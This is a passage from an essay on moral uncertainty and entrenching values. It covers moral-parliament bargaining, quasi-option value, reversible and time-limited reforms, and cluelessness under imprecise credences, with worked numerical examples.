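| Ranked-choice voting | Delegates rank projects, and the one with the fewest first places drops out each round | Shrimp welfare |
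| Approval voting | Delegates approve every allocation that gives them at least 80% of their best possible score | Many causes, with little for standard health projects |
| Moral Marketplace | Each worldview's delegates spend their own share | The widest spread of causes |
| Nash bargaining | Delegates start with their own shares and change the allocation only if all of them gain | Almost the same as Moral Marketplace |

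Nash bargaining made little difference because the delegates found few deals. Rethink Priorities explains that two delegates with different favourite projects will usually pool their money only if both consider some other project more than half as good as their favourite. If each has $100, pooling puts $200 into the shared project. If a delegate considers that project half as good per dollar as her favourite, the $200 is worth as much to her as spending $100 on her favourite.

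The choice of disagreement point also helps explain the wide spread. The tool assumes that if bargaining fails, each worldview's delegates spend their own share of the budget, so a proportional split is built in. Rethink Priorities thinks this assumption suits a group whose departments control their own money better than it suits a single person.

These results come from invented projects and settings that the researchers chose. They spent many hours discussing the numbers and found it hard to agree. Factual assumptions could matter as much as the rule. In another test, with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, the researchers increased the size of one project for raising awareness of existential threats tenfold. It then did well under averaging and Nash bargaining, but still did badly under approval voting. We therefore can't use the tool to decide which rule is right, but it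 shows that people who agree on their credences and the facts can still disagree about what to do.

### How decisions are grouped

Bargainers can trade across several decisions only if they consider them together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a million dollars either to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The pairs below give the scores on utilitarianism and then on common-sense morality:

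| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If she treats the two decisions separately, the bargaining solution is to toss a coin for each. This makes all four outcomes equally likely, so the average score is 0 on both views. If she treats them as one decision, each representative gives way on the issue that matters less to their view, and the solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 on both views. Averaging the two views' scores leads to that outcome whether she treats the decisions separately or together.

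Whether a value change goes ahead can also depend on which other changes are grouped with it. Suppose nothing changes unless all three representatives agree. B's and C's representatives then block provisional adoption of the new value. A's representative blocks a second reform, which would be worth −3 on view A, 3 on view B and 6 on view C. Together, the two changes are worth 3, 2 and 2 on those views, so all three representatives prefer the package to the existing situation.

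The natural remedy is to consider every decision at once, but Newberry and Ord accept that this would be far too complicated to give practical guidance. They suggest calling the parliament for decisions where it seems appropriate, such as those with serious moral stakes and fairly clear options. The verdicts then depend on a judgement about when to call it, which the theory doesn't supply.

If the parliament votes on one pair of options at a time, its judgements can also form a cycle. Suppose a person has a credence of one third in each of three views. The first ranks three sets of values X, Y, Z, the second ranks them Y, Z, X, and the third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A society that started with Y could therefore move to X, then to Z, then back to Y, with two thirds of the delegates calling each step an improvement. Newberry and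 Ord regard this as a major defect, though they think it is nearly unavoidable for a method that avoids fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's argument that a rule for uncertain choices must let tiny chances of enormous payoffs dominate, be too timid about accepting small risks for much larger payoffs, or rank options inconsistently.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was worse than at least one version of averaging, mainly because of the grouping problem and because the model ranks splitting a budget and drawing lots equally. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which is better.

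### Delegates who break their word

Most voting systems sometimes reward people for misrepresenting what they want. Rethink Priorities quotes MacAskill's reply that moral theories can't misrepresent their rankings because they aren't agents. A person who pretended that one of her views ranked the options differently would only be deceiving herself.

Honest delegates could still break a deal. If all 100 have agreed to vote for provisional adoption and A's 45 vote for entrenchment instead, the lottery becomes worth 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 6 = 7.8 on view A, up from 6. The delegates for B and C can also gain by cheating, but if everyone cheats, the result is the original lottery, which is worse than the deal on all three views. The parliament therefore reaches a compromise only if we assume that delegates keep their promises. Because the delegates are imaginary, we can stipulate that they do, and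 that they make no threats. But the more of their behaviour we stipulate, the less we can rely on the analogy with real bargaining to show that the result is fair.

### New views and views nobody has thought of

Splitting a view into versions that agree with each other does not change the bargaining outcome. View A has 45 delegates whether we count it as one view or two, and in the Nash product, multiplying two copies of a gain raised to the power 0.225 gives that gain raised to the power 0.45. Under My Favourite Theory, by contrast, splitting view A could change the verdict.

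Adding a new view is more disruptive. Suppose the observer again includes the religious view, with a credence of 1 in 10,000, on which only entrenchment saves any souls. The number of souls saved doesn't affect the bargaining. But entrenchment has about a 45% chance under the lottery and none under provisional adoption, so the religious view's representative rejects provisional adoption. The lottery is the only option that both she and B's representative would accept, so a view that is almost certainly false blocks a compromise that suited all the others.

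If each view's worst score is the disagreement point, the solution is provisional adoption with about a 0.04% chance of entrenchment, which is only a small concession to the religious view. In a parliament of 10,000 delegates, the single religious delegate could vote for entrenchment and the others could ignore her. Both results seem more reasonable, which is a reason to prefer the parliament, or a different disagreement point, when the observer takes many improbable views seriously.

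Greaves raises a similar problem about views that are indifferent to everything. On such a view every option brings a gain of zero, so every Nash product is zero and all the options tie. The observer could leave out completely indifferent views, but a view on which the decision matters only slightly would still have as much influence as an equally credible view on which it matters enormously.

A view that nobody has thought of has no delegates. In 1700, hardly anyone's parliament would have included a delegate for the interests of farmed animals. An observer could reserve some seats for unknown views, but she would have to guess how their delegates would vote. They might want the society to stay open to new moral arguments, and so vote against entrenching any value. But to instruct them to vote that way, she would already need to believe that keeping values open to change is worthwhile.

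## How duration magnifies mistakes and what reversibility is worth

Whether it is worth keeping values open to change depends on how likely they are to be wrong, how long they would otherwise last, and how well later people could judge them. A simple model, constructed for illustration, combines the three. Let *p* be the chance that a change in values is an improvement. If it is, it makes the world better by *s* units a century, and if it isn't, it makes the world worse by the same amount. It lasts for *T* centuries and would not have happened otherwise. With the existing situation set at 0, its expected value is

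*psT* − (1 − *p*)*sT* = (2*p* − 1)*sT*

### Duration on its own

Suppose *p* is 0.7 and *s* is 1. The expected value of the change is then 4 units if it lasts 10 centuries, 40 if it lasts 100 and 400 if it lasts 1,000. Duration never changes the sign of the expected value, because the possible gain and the possible harm grow by the same factor. If *p* were 0.4, the expected value would be negative at any duration, and more negative the longer the change lasted.

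Someone who maximises expected value therefore can't object to a change just because it will last a long time. If she would accept it for one century, she should accept it for a hundred, provided *p* and *s* stay the same.

The odds that a change is good may vary over time. A norm that suits a farming society may do harm in an industrial one, so someone might be 70% confident that a change is good for the next century but much less confident about its average effect over the next hundred centuries. Bad changes may also last longer than good ones if the people who gain from them entrench them. If a change has a 70% chance of being good, and the good and bad versions would matter equally per year, its expected value becomes negative once the bad version lasts more than 7/3 times as long as the good one. These are good reasons to worry about long-lasting changes, but showing that they apply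 to a particular change takes evidence about that change.

### Letting later people judge

Now suppose that after *L* centuries people judge whether the change was an improvement. They are right with probability *r*, whether the change was good or bad. If they judge it bad, they undo it without any loss.

For the first *L* centuries nothing is different, so that period contributes (2*p* − 1)*L*. After that, the change survives in two cases. With probability *pr* it is good and people correctly keep it, and with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) it is bad and they wrongly keep it. The expected value per century is the first probability minus the second, which simplifies to *r* + *p* − 1. The whole change is worth

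*s*[(2*p* − 1)*L* + (*r* + *p* − 1)(*T* − *L*)]

With *p* = 0.7, *s* = 1, *T* = 100 and *L* = 5, the irreversible change is worth 40. The reversible one is worth:

| Chance that later people judge correctly | Value of the reversible change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5 |
| 0.9 | 59 |
| 0.8 | 49.5 |
| 0.7 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 30.5 |

The reversible value minus the irreversible one is *s*(*r* − *p*)(*T* − *L*). Reversibility therefore adds value only if the probability that later people judge the change correctly, *r*, is greater than the probability that the change is good, *p*. Later people prevent harm when they undo a bad change, which has probability (1 − *p*)*r*, and cause a loss when they undo a good one, which has probability *p*(1 − *r*). These probabilities are equal when *r* = *p*.

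Reversibility can also make a change worth trying when making it permanent would be foolish. If *p* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.9, the irreversible change has an expected value of −20 and the reversible one 27.5. With the same reliability and durations, the reversible change has a positive expected value if *p* is above about 0.14. This supports Anderson's experiments in living, at least where a failed experiment does no more harm per century than a successful one does good.

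But this condition is hard to meet when people are confident. Someone who is 99% sure that abolishing slavery was an improvement should want to make it irreversible unless later generations would judge it correctly more than 99% of the time. That seems right for abolition, but supporters of the Corwin Amendment could have reasoned the same way about protecting slavery. The value of *p* should be the probability, given the evidence, that the change is good, and people often overestimate it. If people who feel 99% sure about such questions are right only 80% of the time, keeping the change reversible is better whenever later people would be right more than 80% of the time.

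The threshold also depends on the assumption that a bad change does as much harm as a good one does good. If a good change brings a gain of *g* per century and a bad one a harm of *h*, reversibility pays when

*r*/(1 − *r*) > *pg*/[(1 − *p*)*h*]

With *p* at 0.7 and the harm twice as large as the gain, *r* needs to exceed only about 0.54.

In this model, later people can only keep the change or undo it, but in reality they might think of something better than either. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, guesses that if civilisation survives this century, its future will be less than a tenth as good as it feasibly could be. He thinks committing now to a particular vision of the future would be a great mistake, because we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. If he is right, entrenching even a good change could rule out a much better one.

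### Quasi-option value

Economists studied the same problem in the 1970s in decisions about building on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced quasi-option value in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. This is the extra value of keeping a choice open when waiting will bring new information. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often.

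The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that a country could clear for farming. Clearing it immediately is worth 200. Keeping it throughout is worth 320 if it turns out to be very valuable, perhaps for its genetic resources, and 60 if it doesn't, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. A planner who has to commit to a plan today will clear the forest immediately, because keeping it is worth only 190 on average. If she can wait and find out how valuable it is, she will keep it in the first case and clear it in the second. That is worth 230 on average, so waiting is the best choice, and the chance to learn adds 40 to the value of keeping the forest for now.

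Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the general argument. Quasi-option value is the average value of the best choices we would make after learning the facts, minus the average value of the best single choice we could make without them. It can't be negative, because someone who learns the facts can always make the choice she would have made without them. Fisher stresses that it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

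With *r* = 1, the benefit of reversibility in the model of value change is a quasi-option value. After five centuries, people who know whether the change was good can expect 0.7 × 95 = 66.5 from the remaining 95 centuries, because they keep the change only if it was good. People who have learned nothing would keep it and expect 0.4 × 95 = 38. The reversible change is therefore worth 28.5 more than the irreversible one.

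When *r* is below *p*, however, reversibility has a negative value in the model, which quasi-option value can never have, because later people act on their own verdict even when it is weak evidence. Suppose *r* is 0.6 and they judge the change bad. Someone who was initially 70% confident that it was good should still be about 61% confident. If later people combined their verdict with the original reasons for the change, they would keep it, and reversibility would do no harm. It does harm only if they have forgotten those reasons or no longer take them seriously, which is quite possible after five centuries.

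Learning can be valuable and still not justify waiting. Suppose a society can't adopt the change provisionally, and must either make it permanent now or leave things alone for five centuries and then decide. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) shows that the society should act now only if doing so is worth more than the option to act later without learning plus the quasi-option value, which is the value that learning adds. Here acting now is worth 40. The option to act later is worth 38 without learning, and perfect learning adds 28.5, so waiting is worth 66.5 and the society should wait. But if *r* were 0.71, learning would add less than 1 unit, which wouldn't make up for the 2 units of expected benefit lost by waiting, so the society should act now.

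Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized a similar concept in the economics of investment, the value of being able to postpone a project. Fisher argued that it was equivalent to quasi-option value, but Traeger shows that the two can differ. In the example with perfect learning, quasi-option value is 28.5, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value, the net gain from postponing, is 66.5 − 40 = 26.5. The 66.5 already includes the benefit of learning, so adding 28.5 to it would count that benefit twice.

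Most changes in values come in degrees, which complicates the theory. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the standard conclusions need modifying if land can be partly developed. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prospect of learning may not favour caution when people are very reluctant to accept less in one period in return for more in another. For value changes, this could apply to the view that no generation should make large sacrifices for later ones.

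There is little evidence on how large quasi-option values are in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents' answers implied that they would want compensation for giving up a year of learning equal to more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

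### Paying for moral information

A society could also try to learn whether a change is good before making it. In the example, knowing this would raise the expected value from 40 to 70, so the society should be willing to give up to 30 units to find out. That is slightly more than the 28.5 units it gains from being able to undo the change after five centuries, because learning first also avoids the harm a bad change would do before then.

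MacAskill and colleagues apply this reasoning to moral questions. They use "moral information" for anything that should change a person's credence in a fundamental moral claim, including arguments and experiences. Its value is how much more choiceworthy, in expectation, the person's decision would be with it than without it.

Their main example is a foundation that can spend $10 million either on preventing malaria, which would provide the equivalent of 100,000 years of healthy human life, or on campaigns that would move 380 million hens from cages to cage-free barns. The foundation's leader thinks there is a 99% chance that moving the hens has no value and a 1% chance that each hen moved is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The campaigns are therefore worth 38,000 years on average, and she should choose malaria prevention. But if she learned that the hens mattered, she would switch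 and gain the equivalent of 3.7 million years. A 1% chance of that gain is worth 37,000 years, so she should be willing to spend up to $3.7 million to find out.

No argument will make the leader certain, so MacAskill and colleagues then suppose that she can only consult the philosophical literature. If its majority view is right 90% of the time, consulting it is worth about $2.3 million. At 75% it is worth about $300,000, and at 70% it is worth nothing, because malaria would remain the better choice even if the majority favoured the hens. The threshold is about 73%, and it comes from the same comparison as in the model with unequal gains and harms. Although the leader is 99% confident in her present view, 73% reliability is enough because she would gain much more by switching correctly than she would lose by switching by mistake.

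The reliability of moral inquiry is hard to judge. MacAskill and colleagues suggest looking at how often a person has changed her mind after studying a question. They credit Christian Tarsney with the objection that frequent changes may reflect overconfidence rather than learning. They reply that people also cling to convenient and conventional views for too long, so the record could mislead in either direction.

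### When undoing a change is difficult or too easy

The model leaves out any loss from undoing a change. Suppose this loss is *c* units. With *r* at 0.9, the chance that later people undo the change is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, so the expected loss is 0.34*c*. Reversibility was worth 19 units, so it would no longer be worth having if *c* were above about 56. Such losses can be large, because people build their lives around the values they have. When Britain abolished slavery in its colonies, it paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation. Undoing a change also can't compensate the people who lived and died under it.

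A more serious problem is that the change may influence the people who judge it. In the model, they are equally likely to be right whether the change was good or bad, but a society that has lived by a value for five centuries will probably approve of it. If they always approve, they keep every change, good or bad, and reversibility is worth nothing even if the law lets them undo the change at any time. If they always recognise a good change but recognise a bad one only half the time, reversibility is worth 14.25 instead of 28.5. It is therefore most valuable when some people remain detached enough from the new value to criticise it.

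Values that are easy to undo can also disappear without anyone judging them. Suppose that after the first five centuries a reversible change has a 1% chance of being lost through drift in each century, while an irreversible one is safe. Even if later people judge perfectly, a good change will last on average for only about 61 of the remaining 95 centuries. The reversible change is then worth about 45, which is still more than the 40 for an irreversible one. With a 2% chance of loss it is worth about 32, and the society would do better to entrench the change. The two are worth the same at about 1.3% a century, and most values have changed much faster than that in the past.

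### When waiting has costs of its own

Advice to wait assumes that the opportunity will still be there. In the example where waiting is worth 66.5 and acting now is worth 40, waiting is better only if the chance that the change will still be possible later is above 60%. Opportunities can be fragile. The British movement against the slave trade, for example, stalled in the reaction to the French Revolution.

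The existing situation may also become permanent. The OECD makes this point about climate change. Warming continues while action is delayed and may be irreversible, so delay doesn't keep every option open. This weakens the argument for waiting until the science improves, which some people make because money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered.

Forethought describes how this could happen to values. If parents could choose their children's values, or people could fix their own, a society might make its current norms permanent without deciding to. People might face pressure to prove their loyalty by making themselves unable to doubt. Forethought also warns against assuming that values will keep changing because they always have, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles.

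If the existing values are about to become fixed, the society has no cautious option. In the example, it has to choose between a permanent change worth 40 and keeping its existing values permanently, which is worth 0, so it should make the change. Anyone who treats the status quo as the safe choice needs to show that later people will still be able to leave it.

### Aversion to risk

So far we have assumed that only the average result matters, but many people would prefer a smaller average benefit with less chance of disaster. The irreversible change in the example has a 70% chance of +100 and a 30% chance of −100. With perfect later judgement, the reversible one has the same 70% chance of +100, but its worst result is −5. A risk-averse person therefore has a reason to prefer the reversible change beyond its higher average.

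Risk aversion can also make duration matter in itself. Suppose someone rates a result of *x* units at 1 − *e*^(−*x*/100), so that each further unit of gain counts for less and each further unit of harm counts for more. She is considering an irreversible change with a 0.7 chance of gaining one unit per century and a 0.3 chance of losing one. If the change lasts 10 centuries, her average rating is 0.7 × 0.095 − 0.3 × 0.105, or about 0.035, and she accepts it. If it lasts 100 centuries, her average rating is 0.7 × 0.632 − 0.3 × 1.718, or about −0.07, and she rejects it. With the same odds and value per century, she rejects any such change that lasts longer than about 85 centuries.

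This result depends on the kind of risk aversion. If she counts every unit of harm as three units, she rejects the change at every duration, because 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 is negative. It isn't obvious that she should have either kind of aversion to moral risk. The units already measure how much better or worse the world would be, so a defender of averaging can ask why a harm should count for more than its size.

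Risk aversion also doesn't always favour existing values. If a society's treatment of animals could be either acceptable or an atrocity, continuing it is riskier than giving it up. Setting the value of the status quo at 0 and measuring every option against it hides this risk, because the value of the status quo is itself uncertain.

### Temporary commitments

A society can try to make a change reversible by putting an end date on it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. It suggests this especially for questions we aren't yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights AI systems should have and who may use resources in space.

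One of its examples is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founding countries began with interim agreements and promised to negotiate permanent ones later. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that the interim terms favoured the United States, which had 60.1% of the votes, and that promising to renegotiate made it possible to agree on them quickly. Talks began in 1969 and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973. The end date helped to secure agreement among countries that might have refused a permanent deal, a benefit the model leaves out.

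Thomas Jefferson proposed a much more general rule in a letter to James Madison. He argued that the earth belongs to the living, and that every constitution and law should therefore expire after 19 years. Under that rule, the constitutional amendment that abolished American slavery in 1865 would have come up for renewal in 1884, when Southern states were driving Black voters from the polls. Whether the rule is good depends on who decides which laws to renew, and in 1884 many of the people with the most at stake would have had little say.

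An end date also means that a law lapses if nobody decides to renew it, whereas an ordinary law would stay in force. Suppose people always judge correctly when they review the change in the example, but without an end date they have only a 50% chance of reviewing it. The remaining 95 centuries are then worth 0.5 × 66.5 + 0.5 × 38, or about 52. If an end date raises the chance of a review to 90%, and the change lapses without one, those centuries are worth 0.9 × 66.5, or about 60. The end date is better here, but it would be worse if it raised the chance of a review only to 75%.

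Britain set an end date on the law that stopped hanging for murder. The 1965 Act would expire on 31 July 1970, and the old law would return, unless both Houses of Parliament voted to keep the new one. The Spectator (1965) warned that only a rash abolitionist would take that vote for granted. In December 1969 the House of Commons voted for permanent abolition by 343 to 185, with the support of the leaders of all three main parties, according to The Sunday Post's *On this day, 1969* (2019). The UK Parliament's record shows that in the House of Lords, Lord Brooke of Cumnor proposed postponing the decision until the full statistics for 1969 were available, and Viscount Dilhorne proposed extending the trial to July 1973, but the Lords agreed to make abolition permanent.

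The trial was more reversible than continued hanging in one respect, because Parliament could reinstate hanging if abolition turned out to be a mistake, but could not undo a wrongful execution. However, if hanging deterred murderers, the trial would have led to more deaths, which were also irreversible. More statistics might have helped a peer who was unsure about deterrence, but they would not have changed the vote of a peer who thought execution wrong even if it deterred murder.

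## When no probability can be given that a change is for the better

The calculations so far have used a single number for the chance that a change in values is an improvement. An observer may think that 0.3 is too pessimistic and 0.8 too optimistic, but have no reason to prefer 0.45 to 0.55. If the change makes the world one unit better or worse per century and lasts 100 centuries, its expected value is −10 at a probability of 0.45 and 10 at 0.55. An arbitrary choice between the two probabilities would then decide whether the society should make the change. Philosophers call this problem "cluelessness".

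### Simple and complex cluelessness

*Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) begins with the distant effects of trivial actions. Someone who helps an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and even a slight delay means they will probably conceive a different one. Everything that child and her descendants do is then partly a result of the help. A campaigner who hands out leaflets against slavery has the same kind of effect on everyone who stops to take one. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) retells the story of Johann Kühberger, who said he had once saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

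We can't expect such effects to cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent side effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, their total will typically be about 100 units from zero, by the same arithmetic as for drifting values. If the foreseeable benefit is 5 units, the chance that the action makes things better overall is only about 52%.

Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. For every story in which the leaflets lead to a tyrant's birth, there is an equally plausible story in which staying at home leads to one. If the campaigner gives both stories the same credence, they add nothing to the expected value of her action, which is still 5 units.

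Greaves's reasoning depends on a principle of indifference, on which we should give equal credence to possibilities when our evidence favours none of them. James Lenman objected that this principle is false, and applying it everywhere does lead to contradictions. Suppose all we know about a book is that its cover has one colour. If we divide the possibilities into red and not red, the chance of red is 1/2, but if we list ten colours, it is 1/10. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, since we all use one when judging the chance of heads for a coin we know nothing about. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

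Complex cluelessness arises when we have specific reasons to expect an action's indirect effects to be good, other specific reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh the two. Campaigning for a value often fits this description. A campaign may spread the value by persuading people. It may also provoke a backlash by giving opponents who would otherwise have stayed quiet a reason to organise. It may discredit the value, especially if it wins and the results are unpopular, as they were with the prohibition of alcohol in the United States. The reasons to expect persuasion and the reasons to expect backlash are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference doesn't tell us to treat them as equally strong.

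The risk of backlash can leave someone unsure whether a campaign would do more good than harm, even if they are sure that the value it promotes is good. Suppose a campaign has a 30% chance of success, which would do 10 units of good, and a smaller chance of a backlash, which would do 30 units of harm. The campaign's expected value is 1.5 units if the chance of backlash is 5%, and −3 if it is 20%. The campaign breaks even at 10%, and the campaigner may have no evidence about whether the chance is above or below that.

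### A range in place of a number

Greaves and Mogensen both consider representing this kind of ignorance with imprecise credences. A person with imprecise credences has a set of probability functions instead of one, so her credence in a single claim may be a range, such as 0.4 to 0.7. Her evidence doesn't favour any number in the range over the others, and she doesn't think that one of them is the correct one. Taking the average, 0.55, would be more precise than she thinks her evidence can support.

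A range of probabilities from below 0.5 to above it also differs from a belief that the change and the existing situation are exactly equal in value. If they were equal, one extra unit of benefit would justify the change. But if the change is worth between −20 and 40 units, an extra unit raises the range to between −19 and 41, and the observer still can't say whether the change is worth making.

She therefore needs a rule for choosing between options whose expected values are ranges. Mogensen considers the maximality rule, on which an option is ruled out only if some other option has a higher expected value on every probability function in the set. We can apply it to the earlier model of reversibility, with *p*, the chance that the change is good, between 0.4 and 0.7:

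| Option | Value if *p* = 0.4 | Value if *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 0 | 0 |
| Make a change that lasts 5 centuries | −1 | 2 |
| Make an irreversible change that lasts 100 centuries | −20 | 40 |
| Make the same change, but let people with perfect judgement undo it after 5 centuries | 37 | 68.5 |

If the change lasts 20 times as long, the range is 20 times as wide. If the society's only options are to make the irreversible change or leave things alone, maximality permits either.

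If the society can also make the reversible change, it should. The ranges for the reversible and irreversible changes overlap, but maximality compares options at the same value of *p*. The reversible change is better by 57 units when *p* is 0.4 and by 28.5 when *p* is 0.7, so maximality rules out the irreversible one. The reversible change is also better than leaving things alone at every value of *p* in the range. The observer can reach this conclusion without choosing a number for *p*.

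The verdict depends on how well later people judge. If they are right with probability *r* and *p* is 0.4, the reversible change is worth −1 + 95(*r* − 0.6), which is zero when *r* is about 0.61. Below that, maximality also permits leaving things alone. It permits the irreversible change once *r* is below 0.7, because if *p* is 0.7, later people would then undo too many good changes.

A precise value for *r* is also hard to give. If we are clueless about a change today, we need some reason to expect that people in five centuries won't be. If *r* could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, the reversible change is worth between −10.5 and 59, and the rule no longer ranks it above doing nothing.

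### Mogensen's conclusion about long-run effects

Mogensen applies maximality to a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to give a critically ill child a special experience. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the foundation saved a young child's life for about $4,500. The Against Malaria Foundation seems obviously better.

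But saving children's lives also affects the size of the population. The population may grow, or parents may respond by having fewer children, and studies disagree about which effect is larger. A larger population might damage the environment, or it might produce more inventions. Any of these effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction. So many people might live in the future that even a tiny change in this risk could outweigh everything else. Mogensen cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

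Mogensen thinks our evidence about these effects is so ambiguous that at least one reasonable probability function will favour Make-A-Wish. Someone who follows maximality and wants only to do the most good therefore need not prefer the malaria charity to Make-A-Wish, or the reverse. He expects the same result in many similar comparisons. He also doubts that projects aimed directly at the far future will do better, because there is little evidence that they work. This doubt would apply to most campaigns to change a society's values for centuries.

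Mogensen admits he can't prove that a rational person's credences must be so spread out, and says his argument relies largely on intuition. He claims only that we can't rule out maximality, not that it is correct. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but says he doesn't know how to defend them without understating our uncertainty.

### Views and consequences nobody has thought of

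A person can't give a credence, even an imprecise one, to a possibility she hasn't thought of. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, calls this problem unawareness. The term also includes possibilities people have thought of only vaguely. For example, "Future people will reform their values wisely" covers too many different futures for an observer to list, let alone evaluate.

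She might try to handle unknown moral views by grouping them together. Suppose she has a credence of 0.8 in the views she knows, on which a change scores 10 on average, and 0.2 in "some view I haven't thought of". The known views contribute 8 to the change's expected value. If the change could score anything from −100 to 100 on the unknown view, its expected value could be anywhere from −12 to 28.

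She could narrow this to exactly 8 by assuming that the unknown considerations cancel out, since she doesn't know which way they point. DiGiovanni (2026) replies in *Cluelessness*, a summary of his argument, that not knowing the direction doesn't make the two sides equal. When we discover a new consideration, we should also change our expectations about the ones we haven't discovered. If the last three discoveries all counted against a reform, the next one may be more likely to do so too. But people tend to discover the considerations that interest them, so past discoveries may be a biased sample.

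This is a good objection to exact cancellation. But the observer may still be able to say something, because a run of discoveries in one direction is some evidence about the next. DiGiovanni thinks this kind of evidence is too ambiguous to settle which action has the best consequences overall. He applies this argument to AI safety, where he finds that reasonable estimates can make the same project look either beneficial or harmful.

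### Whether rational credences must be precise

One response is to reject imprecise credences and say that a rational person should settle on a number and maximise expected value. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, notes that Greaves called this the "sceptical response" and that Mogensen called it naive. Greaves allows that it may be correct. Halstead, commenting in 2019 on the EA Forum post *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, argues that credences should be precise and that a person's average estimates will surely differ from one problem to another.

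The philosopher Adam Elga offers one argument for precision. Suppose a person will be offered two bets in quick succession. The first pays $15 if a certain claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. But if her credence in the claim ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, each bet by itself has an expected value between −$2.50 and $7.50, so maximality lets her refuse both. A society could similarly reject two reforms that would certainly do good together.

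Gustafsson has also used a money pump against this kind of indecision. Suppose a society replaces its existing values, worth 0, with new ones worth between −20 and 40, and then replaces those with a slightly worse version of the old ones, worth −1. Maximality permits each step, but the society ends up worse off than when it started. DiGiovanni answers that the argument assumes people should ignore how they reached their present position. If they may take their earlier choices into account, they can refuse the second step. Similarly, in Elga's case, a person who knows that both bets are coming can plan to accept them.

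Many people choose as if some of their credences were imprecise. Mogensen describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense if the chance of black is below 1/3 and the second if it is above 1/3, so no single probability justifies both. Maximality allows both, but the fact that many people make these choices doesn't show that the choices are rational.

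According to DiGiovanni's summary, Lewis argues that precise credences lead to better decisions in practice and that our guesses about which actions are best are at least slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni replies that we have no direct evidence of this for judgements about all of an action's consequences, because nobody observes them all. A precise credence can help a society make consistent choices. But if 0.45 would have been just as reasonable as 0.55, the society learns nothing new about whether the change is good by choosing 0.55.

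### Whether cluelessness paralyses choice

Under maximality, an observer who can't rank two options may choose either. Greaves contrasts this with a stricter rule that permits an option only if no other option is better on any probability function. If an irreversible change is worth between −20 and 40, depending on the probability function, then under the stricter rule both making the change and refusing it would be wrong.

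Greaves thinks maximality makes such choices seem too easy. It gives the options the same status, as in the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starved because it couldn't choose between two equally good options. Most people choose happily in cases like that, but they feel uneasy about decisions that involve complex cluelessness. She tentatively prefers a third account, on which it is indeterminate whether each option is permissible. But she points out that decisions about going to war, having children or taking a job have the same structure, and most people manage to make them. She concludes that people may be worrying too much about cluelessness, or that she may have misidentified the cause of their unease.

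For value changes, I would be more worried about what the rule permits, one might say, than about paralysis.

 

Maximality would allow a society to entrench a value for 100 centuries even though the chance that the value is good might be only 0.4. A society that chose the option with the best worst case would not entrench the value, because the worst result would then be 0 rather than −20. Mogensen finds this rule too pessimistic, since it requires people to act as if the worst estimate were correct.

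DiGiovanni thinks cluelessness undermines only the reasons that come from adding up all consequences impartially, so people can still be guided by compassion or a rule against dishonesty. On this account, a campaigner who believed that nobody may own another person had a reason to oppose slavery, whatever effects abolition would have in 10,000 years. But as Greaves points out, any plausible moral view gives consequences some weight. The campaigner's reason is therefore decisive only if it outweighs the effects she can't estimate, or if her view gives distant effects little weight.

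### Effects that are predictable enough

Other critics think we can predict more than the argument allows. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues that difficult questions are common, but that we are clueless about a question only if nobody could form a reasonable judgement however carefully they investigated. Halstead adds that similar arguments seem to apply to decisions about his own interests, yet he will still look before stepping into the road.

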